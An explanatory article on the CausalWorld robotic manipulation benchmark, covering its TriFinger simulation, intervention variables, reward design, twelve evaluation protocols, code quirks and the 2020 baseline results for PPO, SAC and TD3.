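# CausalWorld: a robotic manipulation benchmark that tests generalization by intervention

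## What the benchmark was built to test

CausalWorld is a simulated robotics environment, released in October 2020, in which a three-fingered robot moves blocks into goal shapes. It was built to test whether a skill learned under one set of conditions still works under another. The experimenter chooses what changes, such as the weight of a block, the friction of the floor, a colour, or the place where the block has to go.

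The simplest task, pushing one cube across the floor to a target, shows the problem. A learning program controls the robot and practises with the cube's starting place and the target both fixed. With enough practice, the robot gets the cube there. *CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that programs trained this way did badly on new targets, although they coped with new starting positions for the cube. The paper's explanation is that the robot had knocked the cube all over the arena while learning, but had only ever had one target.

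The evidence on heavier cubes is less clear. Ahmed and colleagues describe no comparable failure when only the weight changes. He, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning*, found that all their programs scored lower on tests with values outside the training range, including heavier cubes. But most of those tests also moved the cube and the target.

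### Some terms from reinforcement learning

The programs in question learn by reinforcement learning. An agent acts, the environment returns a number (the reward), and over many attempts the agent shifts its behaviour towards whatever earns more. The thing it learns is a policy, which Zeng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning*, define as a mapping from states to actions. Written out, the agent looks for the policy π that maximises

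J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t, the sum runs over one attempt (an episode), and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The E is an average over the episodes that the training environment produces. If the target never moves in those episodes, a policy that would fail for every other target loses nothing by it.

Ahmed and colleagues tried three model-free methods, meaning methods that learn what to do without learning to predict what the environment will do next:

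- Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gathers fresh experience with the current policy, then changes the policy by a limited amount.
- Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) trains a policy network, the actor, alongside a critic that estimates how much reward each action will bring, and adds a bonus for keeping the actions somewhat random.
- Twin Delayed DDPG (TD3) trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate. SAC uses the same trick, as Wang (2024) notes in *Exploring CausalWorld*.

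The alternative to model-free learning is to learn a world model, which predicts how the environment will change if the agent takes a given action, and to plan with it. World models can have the same weakness as policies. *AnyGoal* (2026) tests them on a task where the recorded experts always push a T-shaped block into one fixed pose. In one variant, the agent has to push the block away from that pose instead, so a model that has learned only the experts' habits should fail.

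Some agents receive exact positions and angles from the simulator. Others receive camera images and usually need an encoder, a network that compresses each image into a short vector of numbers. This vector, called the representation, is the policy's only information about the world.

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions an agent trained in and those it faces in a test. Conditions are out-of-distribution if they fall outside the range or combination the agent met in training. The standard precaution is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator settings at random during training in the hope that one policy will work across all of them.

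### Why a good training score hides the failure

Testing agents only in their training environments can make the worse agent look better. One pushing agent trained with no variation between episodes, and within about 1.5 million time steps the cube it pushed covered more than 90% of the target volume. A second agent, which faced a new target in every episode, had reached only about 80% after 7 million steps. But the second agent generalized better on CausalWorld's wider set of tests.

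Atari games are a clearer example of the same problem, because we can see what the agent learned instead. In Pong, the computer opponent follows the ball, so the height of its paddle is a good guide to the height of the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that had learned to track the opponent. Maps of which pixels matter to such an agent are misleading, because they highlight the ball as well as both paddles. Altering the game reveals the dependence. For instance, the agent plays worse when the opponent is frozen while the ball travels towards the agent. Across 17 games and about 30 alterations, most of which made the game easier, every type of agent tested lost performance overall, though one stayed above human level on average.

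The problem persisted in larger models. LIBERO is a widely used test suite for robot models that take camera images and written instructions, and its test tasks are nearly identical to its training tasks. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) took three models that scored above 90% on LIBERO and moved the objects. Two of them dropped to zero once the displacement passed a small threshold, with the arm reaching for where the object used to be. The third, π0.5, tolerated roughly twice the displacement before it failed too. Newer systems handle some changes better. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a model that still succeeds 88.1% of the time when the camera images are noisy, but it remains weak on unfamiliar object placements, a failure similar to that of the cube-pushing agent six years earlier.

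### What earlier test suites left unclear

By 2020, several benchmark suites allowed researchers to test generalization by training an agent on some tasks and testing it on others. But according to Ahmed and colleagues, nobody knew how much the tasks had in common. They could find no clear way to measure how similar two Atari games are. The robot-arm tasks in Meta-World and RLBench were designed by hand, and it is hard to say how similar opening a door is to opening a drawer. If an agent learns to open doors and then fails at drawers, it may have learned something too narrow, or the two tasks may share too little for us to fairly expect it to succeed.

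Their comparison of CausalWorld with seven earlier suites includes these entries:

| Feature, as judged by Ahmed and colleagues | Atari | Meta-World | RLBench | CausalWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User can set chosen variables | no | no | no | yes |
| Separates kinds of generalization | no | no | no | yes |
| Resembles a real-world setting | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Open-source robot | no | no | no | yes |
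| One success measure for all tasks | yes | no | no | yes |

CausalWorld is marked as having all ten features in the full comparison, but this is less impressive because its makers chose the features. They acknowledge that earlier environments had adjustable parameters, and object mainly that those environments mostly varied them at random and did not give the user full control. The Atari column is also out of date, because Blüml and colleagues have since built more than 224 variations of over 33 games by overwriting the console's memory while the game runs, which amounts to setting chosen variables.

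### Observing and intervening

The "causal" in CausalWorld refers to a particular way of describing such changes. A structural causal model writes every variable as a function of its direct causes and some independent noise. Two variables are enough to see how it works. Let M be the mass of a block in grams, and D the distance in centimetres that a fixed push moves it:

M = U₁

D = 160/M + U₂

U₁ stands for whatever determines which block is on the table, and U₂ for small variations in how the finger lands. Suppose half the blocks weigh 20 grams and half weigh 80 grams. The light ones then move about 8 cm and the heavy ones about 2 cm. A block's mass (M) affects the distance it moves (D), so the causal graph has one arrow, from M to D.

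Someone who watches a block move 2 cm can conclude that it is almost certainly a heavy one. Now suppose that, instead of pushing, someone picks up each block and sets it down exactly 2 cm further along. This is an intervention. It deletes the second equation and puts D = 2 in its place, and the distance no longer carries any information about the mass:

P(M = 80 | D ≈ 2) ≈ 1, but P(M = 80 | do(D = 2)) = 1/2.

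The "do" marks a value that somebody set rather than found. In the other direction, from mass to distance, finding an 80-gram block and making a block weigh 80 grams lead to the same forecast of how far it will move, because nothing else in this small model influences both mass and distance.

A third variable, colour, makes the relevance to robots plainer. If all the heavy blocks are painted red, red blocks will move less in any recording of pushes, and an agent that sees colour but not mass may well learn to push red blocks harder. No amount of further recording will expose the mistake, but painting a light block red will. The block still slides 8 cm under the standard push, so the agent's harder push overshoots.

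An ordinary reinforcement learning agent intervenes in a limited way, by pushing objects and so changing where they are. CausalWorld also lets the experimenter or a training schedule change the environment, including variables the agent cannot observe, such as gravity or mass. Ahmed and colleagues hope that an agent trained through many such changes will learn to separate the relations that always hold from those that held only in a particular setting. The benchmark does not test this directly. It scores how well the blocks end up in place, so an agent could do well without having anything like a causal model.

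Under CausalWorld's definition, an agent generalizes well to a change if it performs equally well after the intervention. How the agent should respond depends on which variable changes. It should act the same way when a block's colour changes but differently when the mass changes, because a heavier block needs a different push. A new goal changes what earns reward.

Equal performance is a strict standard, perhaps too strict for some of these changes. A heavy block on a rough floor may be harder for any controller to move accurately, so a lower score does not prove that the agent learned the wrong thing. Blüml and colleagues make this objection to earlier tests that made games more complex, and therefore prefer changes that people can handle without performing worse. CausalWorld has no such human baseline. The agent's failure when the target moves is stronger evidence that it learned the wrong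 thing, because pushing a cube to a different nearby spot on the same floor is not obviously harder.

### The robot behind the simulation

CausalWorld simulates a real robot called TriFinger. Wüthrich, Widmaier and colleagues, who describe it in *TriFinger* (2020), designed it at New York University and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, and published everything needed to build one. The robot has three identical fingers hanging from a frame around a small arena. Each finger has three joints, so a command is a list of nine numbers, one torque per joint, and the robot receives a new command a thousand times a second. Three cameras surround the arena so that a finger never hides the object from all of them at once.

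TriFinger was designed to be inexpensive. In 2020 the parts for a complete system cost about $5,000, while commercial robot hands typically cost at least 50,000 euros each and still needed an arm to carry them. Breakage is the other obstacle to learning on real hardware, because an untrained agent moves the robot erratically. TriFinger's software limits torque and speed before a command reaches the motors, and the fingers yield when they hit something. Wüthrich and colleagues trained an agent from scratch on the physical robot to reach for points in space, with no object involved. The fingers jerked and collided at first, but after 23 minutes of motion they reached within about 2 cm of their targets. Manipulating objects involves contact, which is harder to simulate accurately because a slight difference in an object's shape can send it in a quite different direction, and policies that work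 in simulation often fail on hardware.

Eight people made CausalWorld, including Manuel Wüthrich, Stefan Bauer and Bernhard Schölkopf, who also helped create TriFinger. The first authors were Ossama Ahmed of ETH Zurich, whose October 2020 master's thesis has nearly the same title as the paper, and Frederik Träuble of the Max Planck Institute. The group also included Yoshua Bengio and Anirudh Goyal of Mila, the Montreal AI institute.

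### Seven requirements

Ahmed and colleagues set out what a benchmark of this kind would need, and defend their design point by point:

1. The environments should be diverse enough to make transfer difficult. The tasks run from shifting one cube to building a structure out of many blocks.
2. Users should be able to intervene on each property by itself, so that a test can single out mass, say, or colour.
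3. It should be possible to turn any environment into any other by gradual steps. This allows tests at graded distances from training, and it allows curricula, which are planned sequences of training conditions, often from easy to hard.
4. The environments should share some causal structure, or there would be nothing to carry over. All of them share at least the robot.
5. One measure of success should apply everywhere. CausalWorld uses fractional success, the share of the goal shape's volume that the blocks fill, from 0 to 1.
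6. Users should find it easy to define training and test conditions, including out-of-distribution ones. Each variable comes with two preset ranges for the purpose.
7. The simulation should have a real counterpart, so that policies can move from one to the other.

CausalWorld differs from earlier suites mainly in requiring separate interventions, an approach that later benchmarks have also taken. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) reports LIBERO-PRO results separately for each type of change, on the grounds that a single success rate cannot show whether a policy copes with new appearances, positions or instructions.

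The freedom to change physical variables in simulation conflicts with the goal of transfer to a real robot, as Ahmed and colleagues admit. A simulator user can weaken gravity between episodes or during one. The physical robot can move a block, but it cannot make the block heavier or weaken gravity. Transfer is therefore possible only for tasks limited to variables the robot can physically change, and the interventions that go furthest beyond ordinary benchmarks are the hardest to check on hardware.

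## The simulated environment and the variables it lets users change

CausalWorld is a Python package that runs on the Bullet physics engine. An experiment starts with a task generator, which puts blocks in the arena, sets the goal shape they have to fill, and keeps the list of variables a user may change.

### One episode, step by step

In Pushing, the simplest task, the generator places a 6.5 cm cube on the floor and marks a goal of the same size elsewhere on it. The goal is only a visual marker, so the fingers and the cube pass through it. By default, the cube and the goal are in the same places in every episode, according to CausalWorld's *Task distributions*. An agent trained on these defaults practises with only one goal, as did the cube-pushing agent that later failed on new goals.

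The agent receives an observation and returns an action, which is a list of nine numbers. The simulator applies the action for ten time steps of 1/250 second each, so by default the agent makes 25 decisions a second. After each action, the agent receives a new observation, a reward, a flag that marks the end of the episode, and a dictionary of extra information such as the current score.

An episode lasts 10 seconds per block, which gives a Pushing agent 250 decisions. This length is calculated in CausalWorld's *Source code for causal_world.task_generators.base_task*, the file on which all the task generators build. A comment in the code gives the figure as 5 seconds, but the code computes 10. Fixed blocks count too, so the barrier in Pick and Place adds another 10 seconds.

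Success does not end an episode early. If the robot lifts a cube to its goal three seconds into a ten-second episode, it has to hold the cube there for the remaining seven seconds to keep earning the full reward.

### The eight task generators

| Generator | What the robot has to do |
|---|---|
| Pushing | Move one cube to a goal on the floor |
| Picking | Lift one cube and hold it at a set height, 15 cm by default |
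| Pick and Place | Lift one cube and put it down behind a fixed barrier |
| Stacking2 | Stack two blocks in a given place |
| Towers | Build a tower from small blocks |
| Stacked Blocks | Build a wall that a small error can bring down |
| Creative Stacked Blocks | Build a structure when the goal shows only part of it |
| General | Restore a random arrangement of blocks |

The default tower is a single column of five 3.5 cm cubes (CausalWorld, *Source code for causal_world.task_generators.towers*). The General task generator drops blocks from the air, five by default, waits for them to come to rest, and uses the resulting heap as the goal, which ensures that the goal is stable (CausalWorld, *Source code for causal_world.task_generators.general*).

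In a ninth generator, Reaching, the three fingers have to touch three points in space. It involves no blocks and is meant as a first check that an agent works at all.

### What the agent controls and what it observes

By default, the nine numbers in an action are target angles for the nine joints. Users can instead choose to specify joint torques or the coordinates of the three fingertips. According to a comment in CausalWorld's main class, the fingertip mode is not deterministic because it relies on Bullet to calculate the joint angles that would put each fingertip in place. This makes it a poor choice for an experiment that compares the results of the same actions on a light cube and a heavy one.

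Observations come in two forms. A structured observation is a vector of exact quantities from the simulator. The first 28 numbers are the time left, the angles and speeds of the nine joints, and the coordinates of the fingertips. Each movable block then adds 17 numbers for its type, size, position, orientation, and linear and angular velocity. Each block-shaped piece of the goal and each fixed block adds 11. A Pushing agent therefore receives 28 + 17 + 11 = 56 numbers, and an agent stacking two blocks receives 84.

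The structured observation vector leaves out mass, friction, gravity and colour. An agent can learn that a cube is heavy only from how it moves, and a policy that looks at one observation at a time is unlikely to work this out. Colour changes cannot affect an agent that uses structured observations, so every such agent passes a colour test. The vector's length also differs between tasks. A standard network trained on the 56 inputs in Pushing cannot accept the 84 in the two-block task, so a Pushing agent cannot attempt that task without a change to its design.

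The pixel observation consists of six images. Three come from cameras around the robot and show the blocks and the robot's fingers. The other three show the goal shape from the same viewpoints, without the fingers. The agent gets no other input, and because the images are stills, it cannot tell from one observation whether a block is moving.

### How the score works

In the formula for fractional success, B₁, B₂, … are the movable blocks and G₁, G₂, … the pieces of the goal:

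F = Σⱼ Σᵢ vol(Bᵢ ∩ Gⱼ) / Σⱼ vol(Gⱼ).

If a 6.5 cm cube stops 1 cm short of its goal along one axis, 5.5 cm of its 6.5 cm length overlaps the goal, so F is 5.5/6.5, or about 0.85. If the cube is 1 cm off along both floor axes, F drops to about 0.72. A task counts as solved when F exceeds 0.9, which for this cube means an error below 0.65 cm if it is off along only one axis. In a tower of two equal blocks, F is 0.5 if the robot places only the lower one.

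The measure does not account for rotation, because the code stores each block and each goal piece as a box with sides parallel to the arena's axes. A cube that sits exactly on its goal but is turned by 45 degrees scores 1, although it fills only about 83% of the goal.

An agent can also score in Picking without doing anything. The lowest preset goal is centred 8 cm above the floor, so its bottom is at 4.75 cm, while the top of a cube resting on the floor is at 6.5 cm. The untouched cube fills about 27% of this goal. Picking scores therefore need to be compared with the score of an agent that does nothing.

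### Why the agents needed extra rewards

An agent could learn from F alone, and the user can make the signal even sparser by setting the reward to 1 when F exceeds 0.9 and 0 otherwise. But an untrained agent gets very little information from F. Until a finger touches the cube, F stays the same whatever the robot does. Even a push that moves the cube closer to its goal may earn no reward, because a cube that starts 20 cm from its goal and stops 10 cm away has an F of 0 at both positions.

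Ahmed and colleagues therefore add dense rewards, which pay for progress at every step. For Pushing the reward is

r = F + 750 (fₜ₋₁ − fₜ) + 250 (gₜ₋₁ − gₜ),

where f is the combined distance from the three fingertips to the cube and g is the distance from the cube to its goal, both in metres. The larger weight draws the fingers to the cube, and the smaller one rewards moving the cube the right way.

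The environment then multiplies the reward by the length of each decision step, 0.04 seconds. One second with the cube exactly in place therefore earns 1. Moving the cube 10 cm closer to the goal also earns 250 × 0.1 × 0.04 = 1. The agent loses the same amount if it moves the cube back, so apart from discounting, it gains nothing by pushing the cube back and forth.

Picking needs more guidance, so CausalWorld's *Source code for causal_world.task_generators.picking* defines dense reward terms for bringing the fingers to the cube, bringing the cube closer to the goal height, and keeping it near the centre of the arena. It also adds a small penalty for jerky joint movements. Someone who knows how to do the task has to write these terms, and they get harder to write as the structures get bigger. Towers and General have no dense terms by default.

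### The variables and their two ranges

Each variable has one range for training, called space A, and another for out-of-distribution tests, called space B. The table lists the ranges for the main variables. These come from the code, except for gravity's, which appear only in the paper.

| Variable | Space A | Space B |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity (downward, m/s²) | 7 to 10 | 4 to 7 |
| Floor friction (coefficient) | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
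| Block mass | 15 to 45 g | 45 to 100 g |
| Block size (each side) | 5.5 to 7.5 cm | 7.5 to 9.5 cm |
| Block colour (each of red, green, blue) | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Block position (distance from centre) | 0 to 11 cm | 11 to 15 cm |
| Goal height in Picking | 8 to 20 cm | 20 to 25 cm |

Users can also change the friction and colour of the stage around the floor, the colour and size of the goal, the robot's starting joint angles, and the mass and colour of each part of its fingers.

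The space A and space B ranges in each pair in the table share an endpoint. A 45-gram block belongs to both spaces, while a 44-gram block belongs only to A and a 46-gram block only to B, even though they behave almost identically. The typical difference is larger, since the midpoint of the mass range is 30 grams in space A and 72.5 grams in space B. But an average score over space B mixes tests barely outside the training range with tests far outside it. A researcher who wants a clear gap between the spaces has to exclude values near the shared endpoint.

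The code also reverses the paper's colour assignments, which put dark blocks, goals and floors in space A and bright ones in space B. This doesn't matter within a single study, but two studies that both report a colour test in space B could have tested opposite changes.

Two details of the code can undo the separation between the spaces:

- The software has a function that makes one random change to the environment. When the user has selected space B, this function still draws its values from space A, which looks like a slip in the code. A researcher who used it for an out-of-distribution test would be testing on training values.
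- In Picking, resizing the block resets the lower limit for the goal height to half the height of the block, in both spaces. After that, a goal drawn from space B can be anywhere from the floor to 25 cm up, a range that includes all of space A.

Neither problem affects a user who sets each value by hand.

### Making an intervention

To make the cube weigh 80 grams, a user writes one line:

`env.do_intervention({'tool_block': {'mass': 0.08}})`

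Here `tool_block` is the name of the movable block, and the mass is in kilograms. The software then goes through four steps:

1. It checks that the new value lies in the space the user selected. The default is A and B together. If the value lies outside, the software refuses the change.
2. It adjusts other variables that would conflict with the new value. In Picking, for instance, a new block size also becomes the new goal size, because otherwise the block could not fill the goal exactly.
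3. It saves the current state, makes the change, and runs the physics for one tick to look for impossible results.
4. If it finds one, it restores the saved state. In every case it returns a flag for success or failure, along with a new observation.

CausalWorld's *Source code for causal_world.envs.scene.stage* defines which scenes count as impossible. Two objects may not overlap by more than 3 cm, at least half of each goal piece must lie inside the arena, and no goal piece may extend more than 1 cm below the floor. The software also checks the robot's pose. It skips all these checks when a change adds or removes blocks, because restoring the old scene would be difficult. A code comment describes this exception as "a hack for now".

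One example in CausalWorld's *Getting Started* is meant to fail. The user selects space B and then requests a stage colour from space A, which the software rejects. The log reads "Invalid Intervention was just executed!" even though the scene hasn't changed, so the user has to check the returned flag to see whether the intervention worked. The software also rejects changes to gravity, because the code defines no range for it, so the user has to turn off the range check to change it.

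An intervention made this way lasts until the end of the episode. A separate command, `set_starting_state`, makes the change part of the starting conditions for every later episode. With the two commands, a user can compare an agent whose cube is heavy from the start with one whose cube becomes heavy halfway through.

### Intervention actors and curricula

Training runs to millions of steps, so nobody makes these changes by hand. An intervention actor makes them instead. CausalWorld's *Intervention Actors* lists six ready-made ones:

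- one that sets new goals
- one that moves and turns the blocks
- one that changes the starting angles of the joints
- one that changes colours
- one that changes physical properties such as mass and friction
- one that changes everything at random except the joints.

A curriculum in CausalWorld is a list of actors, each with four numbers that set when it acts: the first episode, the last episode, the interval in episodes between changes, and the time step within the episode. For an actor that changes goals, the settings (0, 1000000000, 1, 0) give the agent a new goal at the start of every episode for practically all of training, which amounts to domain randomisation over goals. With (5000, 20000, 2, 125), an actor that controls floor friction would change it halfway through every second Pushing episode, from episode 5,000 to episode 20,000.

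This design makes fixed schedules easy to write, but schedules that respond to the agent take more work because an actor receives the current values of the variables and not the agent's score. For example, to make the blocks heavier once the agent has mastered light ones, a researcher has to write a new actor and find another way to give it the agent's score.

Combining actors also carries a small risk of losing a change. If two actors act on the same block at the same moment, one changing its position and the other its mass, the software keeps only the change from the actor later in the list.

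### What "causal" means in this simulator

*CausalWorld Overview*, the front page of the documentation by Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, in *CausalWorld Overview*, advertises "many causal and non-causal variables". The software itself does not label them. Mass and colour sit side by side in the same list, and a user changes them with the same command. The difference between them lies in what they affect, and three simplified equations make it visible:

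next state = f(state, action; mass, friction, gravity)

image = h(state; colours)

reward = R(state; goal).

Changing a mass alters the transition function f, so the same push has a different result, while changing a colour alters only the observation function h. The code applies friction changes through the physics engine's motion settings and colour changes through its rendering settings. A new goal changes the reward function R but not the physics, although the agent also sees the new goal in its observation.

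Some variables, such as block size, belong in more than one equation. Size affects how a block moves, how it looks and how much of the goal it fills. In Picking, changing the size also changes the goal, so users can change two variables when they think they have changed only one. Size and mass are separate variables in the simulator, so a block can double in volume without getting heavier, although the two normally go together in real objects.

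The word "intervention" also has a weaker meaning for some variables than for others. Nothing inside the simulator causes a block's mass, so setting the mass to a value is equivalent to observing that value, as in the earlier two-variable example. The robot's pushes do cause a block's position, so moving a block in the middle of an episode is an intervention in the full sense.

For most of the variables in the table, the benchmark could be described without causal vocabulary, as a simulator with adjustable settings. The causal framing is more useful when variables are correlated in training, as in the earlier example of heavy blocks painted red. CausalWorld can run the test with a light red block, but its ready-made actors have no option for tying colour to mass, so the researcher has to build that correlation into training first.

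### No ready-made causal graph

Ahmed and colleagues present CausalWorld as a benchmark for causal structure, but its main class has no function that returns the correct causal graph, against which users could check a graph that an agent has learned. The class can return the true value of every variable at every step, which is enough to test whether an agent has recovered the right variables, but not whether it has found the right arrows between them.

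A researcher can write the causal graph by hand but must first choose a time scale. Within a single time step, a finger affects a cube only if they are touching, so the graph has an arrow between them only during contact. Over a whole episode, the fingers affect the cube in almost every successful attempt, so the arrow is always there. Both graphs are correct, but studies that used different ones could not compare their scores.

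A researcher can instead find the arrows experimentally by saving the state, changing one variable, repeating the same actions, and comparing the results. The software has commands for saving and restoring a state, but according to a note in the code, they do not work if an intervention takes place in between, as this experiment requires. The researcher therefore has to start a new episode for each comparison and set up the same starting conditions again.

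### The state of the software

The code is free to use and modify under the MIT licence. Ahmed and colleagues' repository dates from June 2020, and the documentation describes version 1.2. Development seems to have stopped, as the last change to the repository was on 1 November 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. In September 2025 the index listed three open issues and 227 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. The owners had not archived the project, although they had archived the simulator for the Real Robot Challenge, a related competition on the same robot.

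CausalWorld takes some effort to run today. Its training examples depend on old libraries, including the first version of Stable Baselines (a collection of reinforcement learning methods), and on functions kept in TensorFlow only for compatibility with TensorFlow 1. The environment also uses the original interface of OpenAI's Gym, in which each step returns four values. Steps in Gym's successor, Gymnasium, return five, so current learning libraries need an adapter to train agents in CausalWorld.

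## The twelve evaluation protocols and the first baseline results

Even with spaces A and B defined, the experimenter has to decide which conditions an agent may train in and which it will be tested in afterwards. For their own agents, Ahmed and colleagues used three training curricula and a standard set of evaluation protocols. Each protocol is a fixed test that specifies which variables change between episodes and which space their new values come from.

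### Training space and evaluation space

The allowed training space is the set of values that training conditions can take, and the evaluation space is the equivalent set for tests. In the simplest arrangement, the software draws a new point from the relevant space at the start of every episode. If the two spaces are identical and only the positions of the objects and the robot vary, the result is an ordinary reinforcement learning benchmark, which tests agents in the same space they trained in.

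An out-of-distribution test needs two different spaces, and what it measures depends on how they differ. Take just three variables: the block's mass, the floor's friction and the goal. Suppose an agent trains on

A_mass × A_friction × A_goal,

which means that each variable can take any value in its own space A, in any combination. Testing the agent on B_mass × B_friction × B_goal changes everything at once, so a failure could come from any of the three. The more informative test replaces a single factor:

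B_mass × A_friction × A_goal.

Here friction and goals are the same as in training, so if the agent scores lower than it does in the training space, the heavier blocks are the cause. Repeating the test with only friction changed, and then with only the goal changed, gives a separate score for each kind of generalization.

This reasoning holds only if the agent trained across the whole training space. An agent trained with one mass, one friction and one goal also faces unfamiliar friction and goals in this test, so a low score may not be due to the change in mass.

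Replacing one factor at a time also misses combinations. An agent might manage a heavy block or a rough floor but not both together. The paper's main list has 14 variables, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 ways to assign each one to A or B. Any practical set of tests leaves out nearly all of these.

### The twelve protocols

| Protocol | Variables that change each episode | Space |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | none | – |
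| P1 | block mass | A |
| P2 | block mass | B |
| P3 | block size | A |
| P4 | block pose | A |
| P5 | goal pose | A |
| P6 | block pose, goal pose | B |
| P7 | block pose, goal pose, block mass | A |
| P8 | block pose, goal pose, block mass | B |
| P9 | block pose, goal pose, block mass, floor friction | B |
| P10 | all | A |
| P11 | all | B |

A pose is a position plus an orientation. In their counterfactual study, He and colleagues reprint this table but assign P0 to space A, where the original has a dash. The difference is harmless because the default tasks in the 2020 experiment lie in space A. CausalWorld's software guide, *Evaluation Protocols*, also matches the table on P11, which it defines as the fully random protocol in space B.

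P2 departs from the product formula by keeping friction, block size and the goal at their default values instead of drawing them from space A. Every episode is then the same scene with a different block mass, which makes the test easy to interpret. But the test measures robustness to mass only around that default scene, and an agent could do worse with heavy blocks elsewhere in space A.

The default block in Picking weighs 20 grams, according to CausalWorld's code. P1 draws the block's mass uniformly from 15 to 45 grams, so five-sixths of its episodes have a heavier block than the default. In P2 the block weighs 2.25 to 5 times as much as the default.

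All twelve protocols make their changes at the start of the episode. The paper's table lists time step 0 for every protocol, and CausalWorld's code for protocols on named variables draws new values only at that step. The software can make a block heavier halfway through an episode, but none of the protocols does this, so they do not test whether an agent can adjust in the middle of a task.

The protocol that changes "all" variables still leaves some fixed. At the start of each episode, CausalWorld's *Source code for causal_world.evaluation.protocols.fully_random_protocol* randomly chooses to change either sizes or positions, never both. It never changes the robot's starting joint angles. Gravity also stays fixed because the released code has no range for it.

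The choice between sizes and positions applies to the whole scene, so the cube and the goal stay at their default positions in about half of the P11 episodes in Pushing. P9 changes fewer variables but moves the cube and the goal in every episode. An agent could therefore score higher on P11 than on P9 without being robust to more kinds of change.

The paper describes twelve protocols for each task but reports Stacking2 results for only eleven. The block-size test is missing, so each later protocol's number is one lower. For example, P5 tests new goals from space A in Pushing, but new block and goal poses from space B in Stacking2. Protocols therefore need to be matched across the two tasks by their variables, not their numbers.

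Each agent plays 200 episodes per protocol, the default in CausalWorld's *Source code for causal_world.evaluation.protocols.protocol*. Its score is the average fractional success at the last time step, so an agent that pushes the cube onto the goal and then completely past it gets no credit for having reached it. The standard error of an agent's average is at most about 0.035, so a gap of a few hundredths between two protocols may be due to chance.

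### How the researchers trained 180 agents

The 2020 experiment covered four tasks: Pushing, Picking, Pick and Place, and Stacking2. On each task, Ahmed and colleagues trained agents with PPO, SAC and TD3 under three curricula:

- **Default training:** nothing changes between episodes.
- **Goal randomisation:** every episode has a new goal position and orientation from space A.
- **Full randomisation:** every episode has new values from space A for all variables at once.

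CausalWorld repeated each combination with five random seeds, which gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 180 agents. If each agent was tested on every protocol for its task, the evaluation took 423,000 episodes.

Every policy was a small network with two layers of 256 units. PPO trained for up to 100 million time steps on 20 parallel workers, while SAC and TD3 trained for 10 million. At the default rate of 25 decisions a second, 100 million steps are about 46 days of robot time, or 400,000 episodes of Pushing. SAC and TD3 can learn from fewer steps because they store old experience and reuse it, but a failure after 10 million steps is still weak evidence of how they would do after 100 million.

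The discount factor also differed between methods, at 0.99 for PPO, 0.96 for TD3 and 0.95 for SAC. At the default control rate, a reward two seconds away keeps 61% of its value for a PPO agent, 13% for a TD3 agent and 8% for a SAC agent. The TD3 and SAC agents therefore had little incentive to prepare for rewards several seconds away, which matters in a 20-second stacking episode.

All 180 agents had the help of hand-designed dense rewards. With the sparse reward alone, Ahmed and colleagues saw no success at all.

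### One block solved, two blocks not

Given enough experience, the model-free methods solved all three single-block tasks for the kinds of goals they trained on. Videos on Ahmed and colleagues' project website give a rough idea of how much experience PPO needed. They show its agents training for up to 14 million steps in Pushing, 50 million in Pick and Place, and 60 million in Picking.

No method solved Stacking2. The scores stayed below 0.5, and Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the agents learned only to push the lower block into place. This is plausible, because placing the lower block is much like Pushing, which the same methods could learn. But the average score doesn't prove it, since an agent that built the whole tower in 40% of episodes and placed nothing in the rest would score 0.4.

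The reward for stacking may be part of the problem. The agent first earns reward for bringing its fingers to the lower block and the lower block to its goal. In the formula as printed, the reward switches to the upper block once the distances from the three fingertips to the lower block add up to less than 2 cm. That seems impossible for a solid block if its position means its centre. Even the smallest block in the preset ranges is 5.5 cm wide, so a fingertip on its surface is at least 2.75 cm from the centre, and the three distances add up to more than 8 cm.

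The formula is probably a misprint for the distance between the lower block and its goal. If the agents did train on the printed version, they received no dense reward for the upper block. Even with the corrected formula, an agent that knocks the lower block more than 2 cm out of place while handling the upper one loses the dense reward for the upper one. Anyone repeating the experiment should check which reward the code applies, because CausalWorld's documentation lists ready-made dense rewards only for Reaching and the single-block tasks.

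### What the Pushing agents could and could not transfer

The paper discusses the protocol results in detail only for Pushing. Agents with default training did well on the default task (P0) and on new starting poses (P4) but badly on new goals (P5). Agents trained with goal randomisation performed similarly but also coped with new goals. Agents trained with full randomisation learned no useful skill to transfer.

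The goal never moves in default training, so those agents did not need to learn to aim for different positions. When it does move, the network receives input values it never had to respond to in training. A new mass has a different effect because the observation does not include mass. The agent's initial inputs are familiar, and the change shows only in how the cube moves when pushed.

The success of goal randomisation is limited evidence of generalization, because P5 draws its goals from space A, the same space used to train these agents. They had learned to aim at any goal in that range, which the default agents had not, but P5 did not test them out of distribution. Goals from space B appear only in P6, P8, P9 and P11, always along with other changes.

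### Why did full randomisation teach so little?

Even after 100 million steps, agents under full randomisation rarely achieved any significant success. Ahmed and colleagues offer two explanations and leave the choice between them open:

- The agents may need more data and more optimisation steps, because the task is much harder.
- There may be no single strategy that works for every setting. The agents cannot observe variables such as mass and friction, so they need a policy that works whatever the values are.

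Further experiments could separate these two explanations. A longer training run should help if the agents only needed more training, but it will not help if no single strategy works. In that case, telling the agent the mass and friction should help. Giving it a memory should also help, because an agent that remembers how far the cube moved after the last push can estimate how heavy it is.

For Pushing, the lack of a universal strategy seems the less likely explanation. The force needed to keep a block sliding is proportional to its mass times the friction coefficient, so within space A the heaviest block on the roughest floor needs six times as much force as the lightest block on the smoothest floor. That range is wide for a single blind push, but the agent gets the cube's position many times a second and can keep pushing until the cube reaches its goal. A compromise policy should also get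 some of the cubes to their goals and earn a mediocre score. The nearly flat training curves suggest instead that the agents never began to learn the task.

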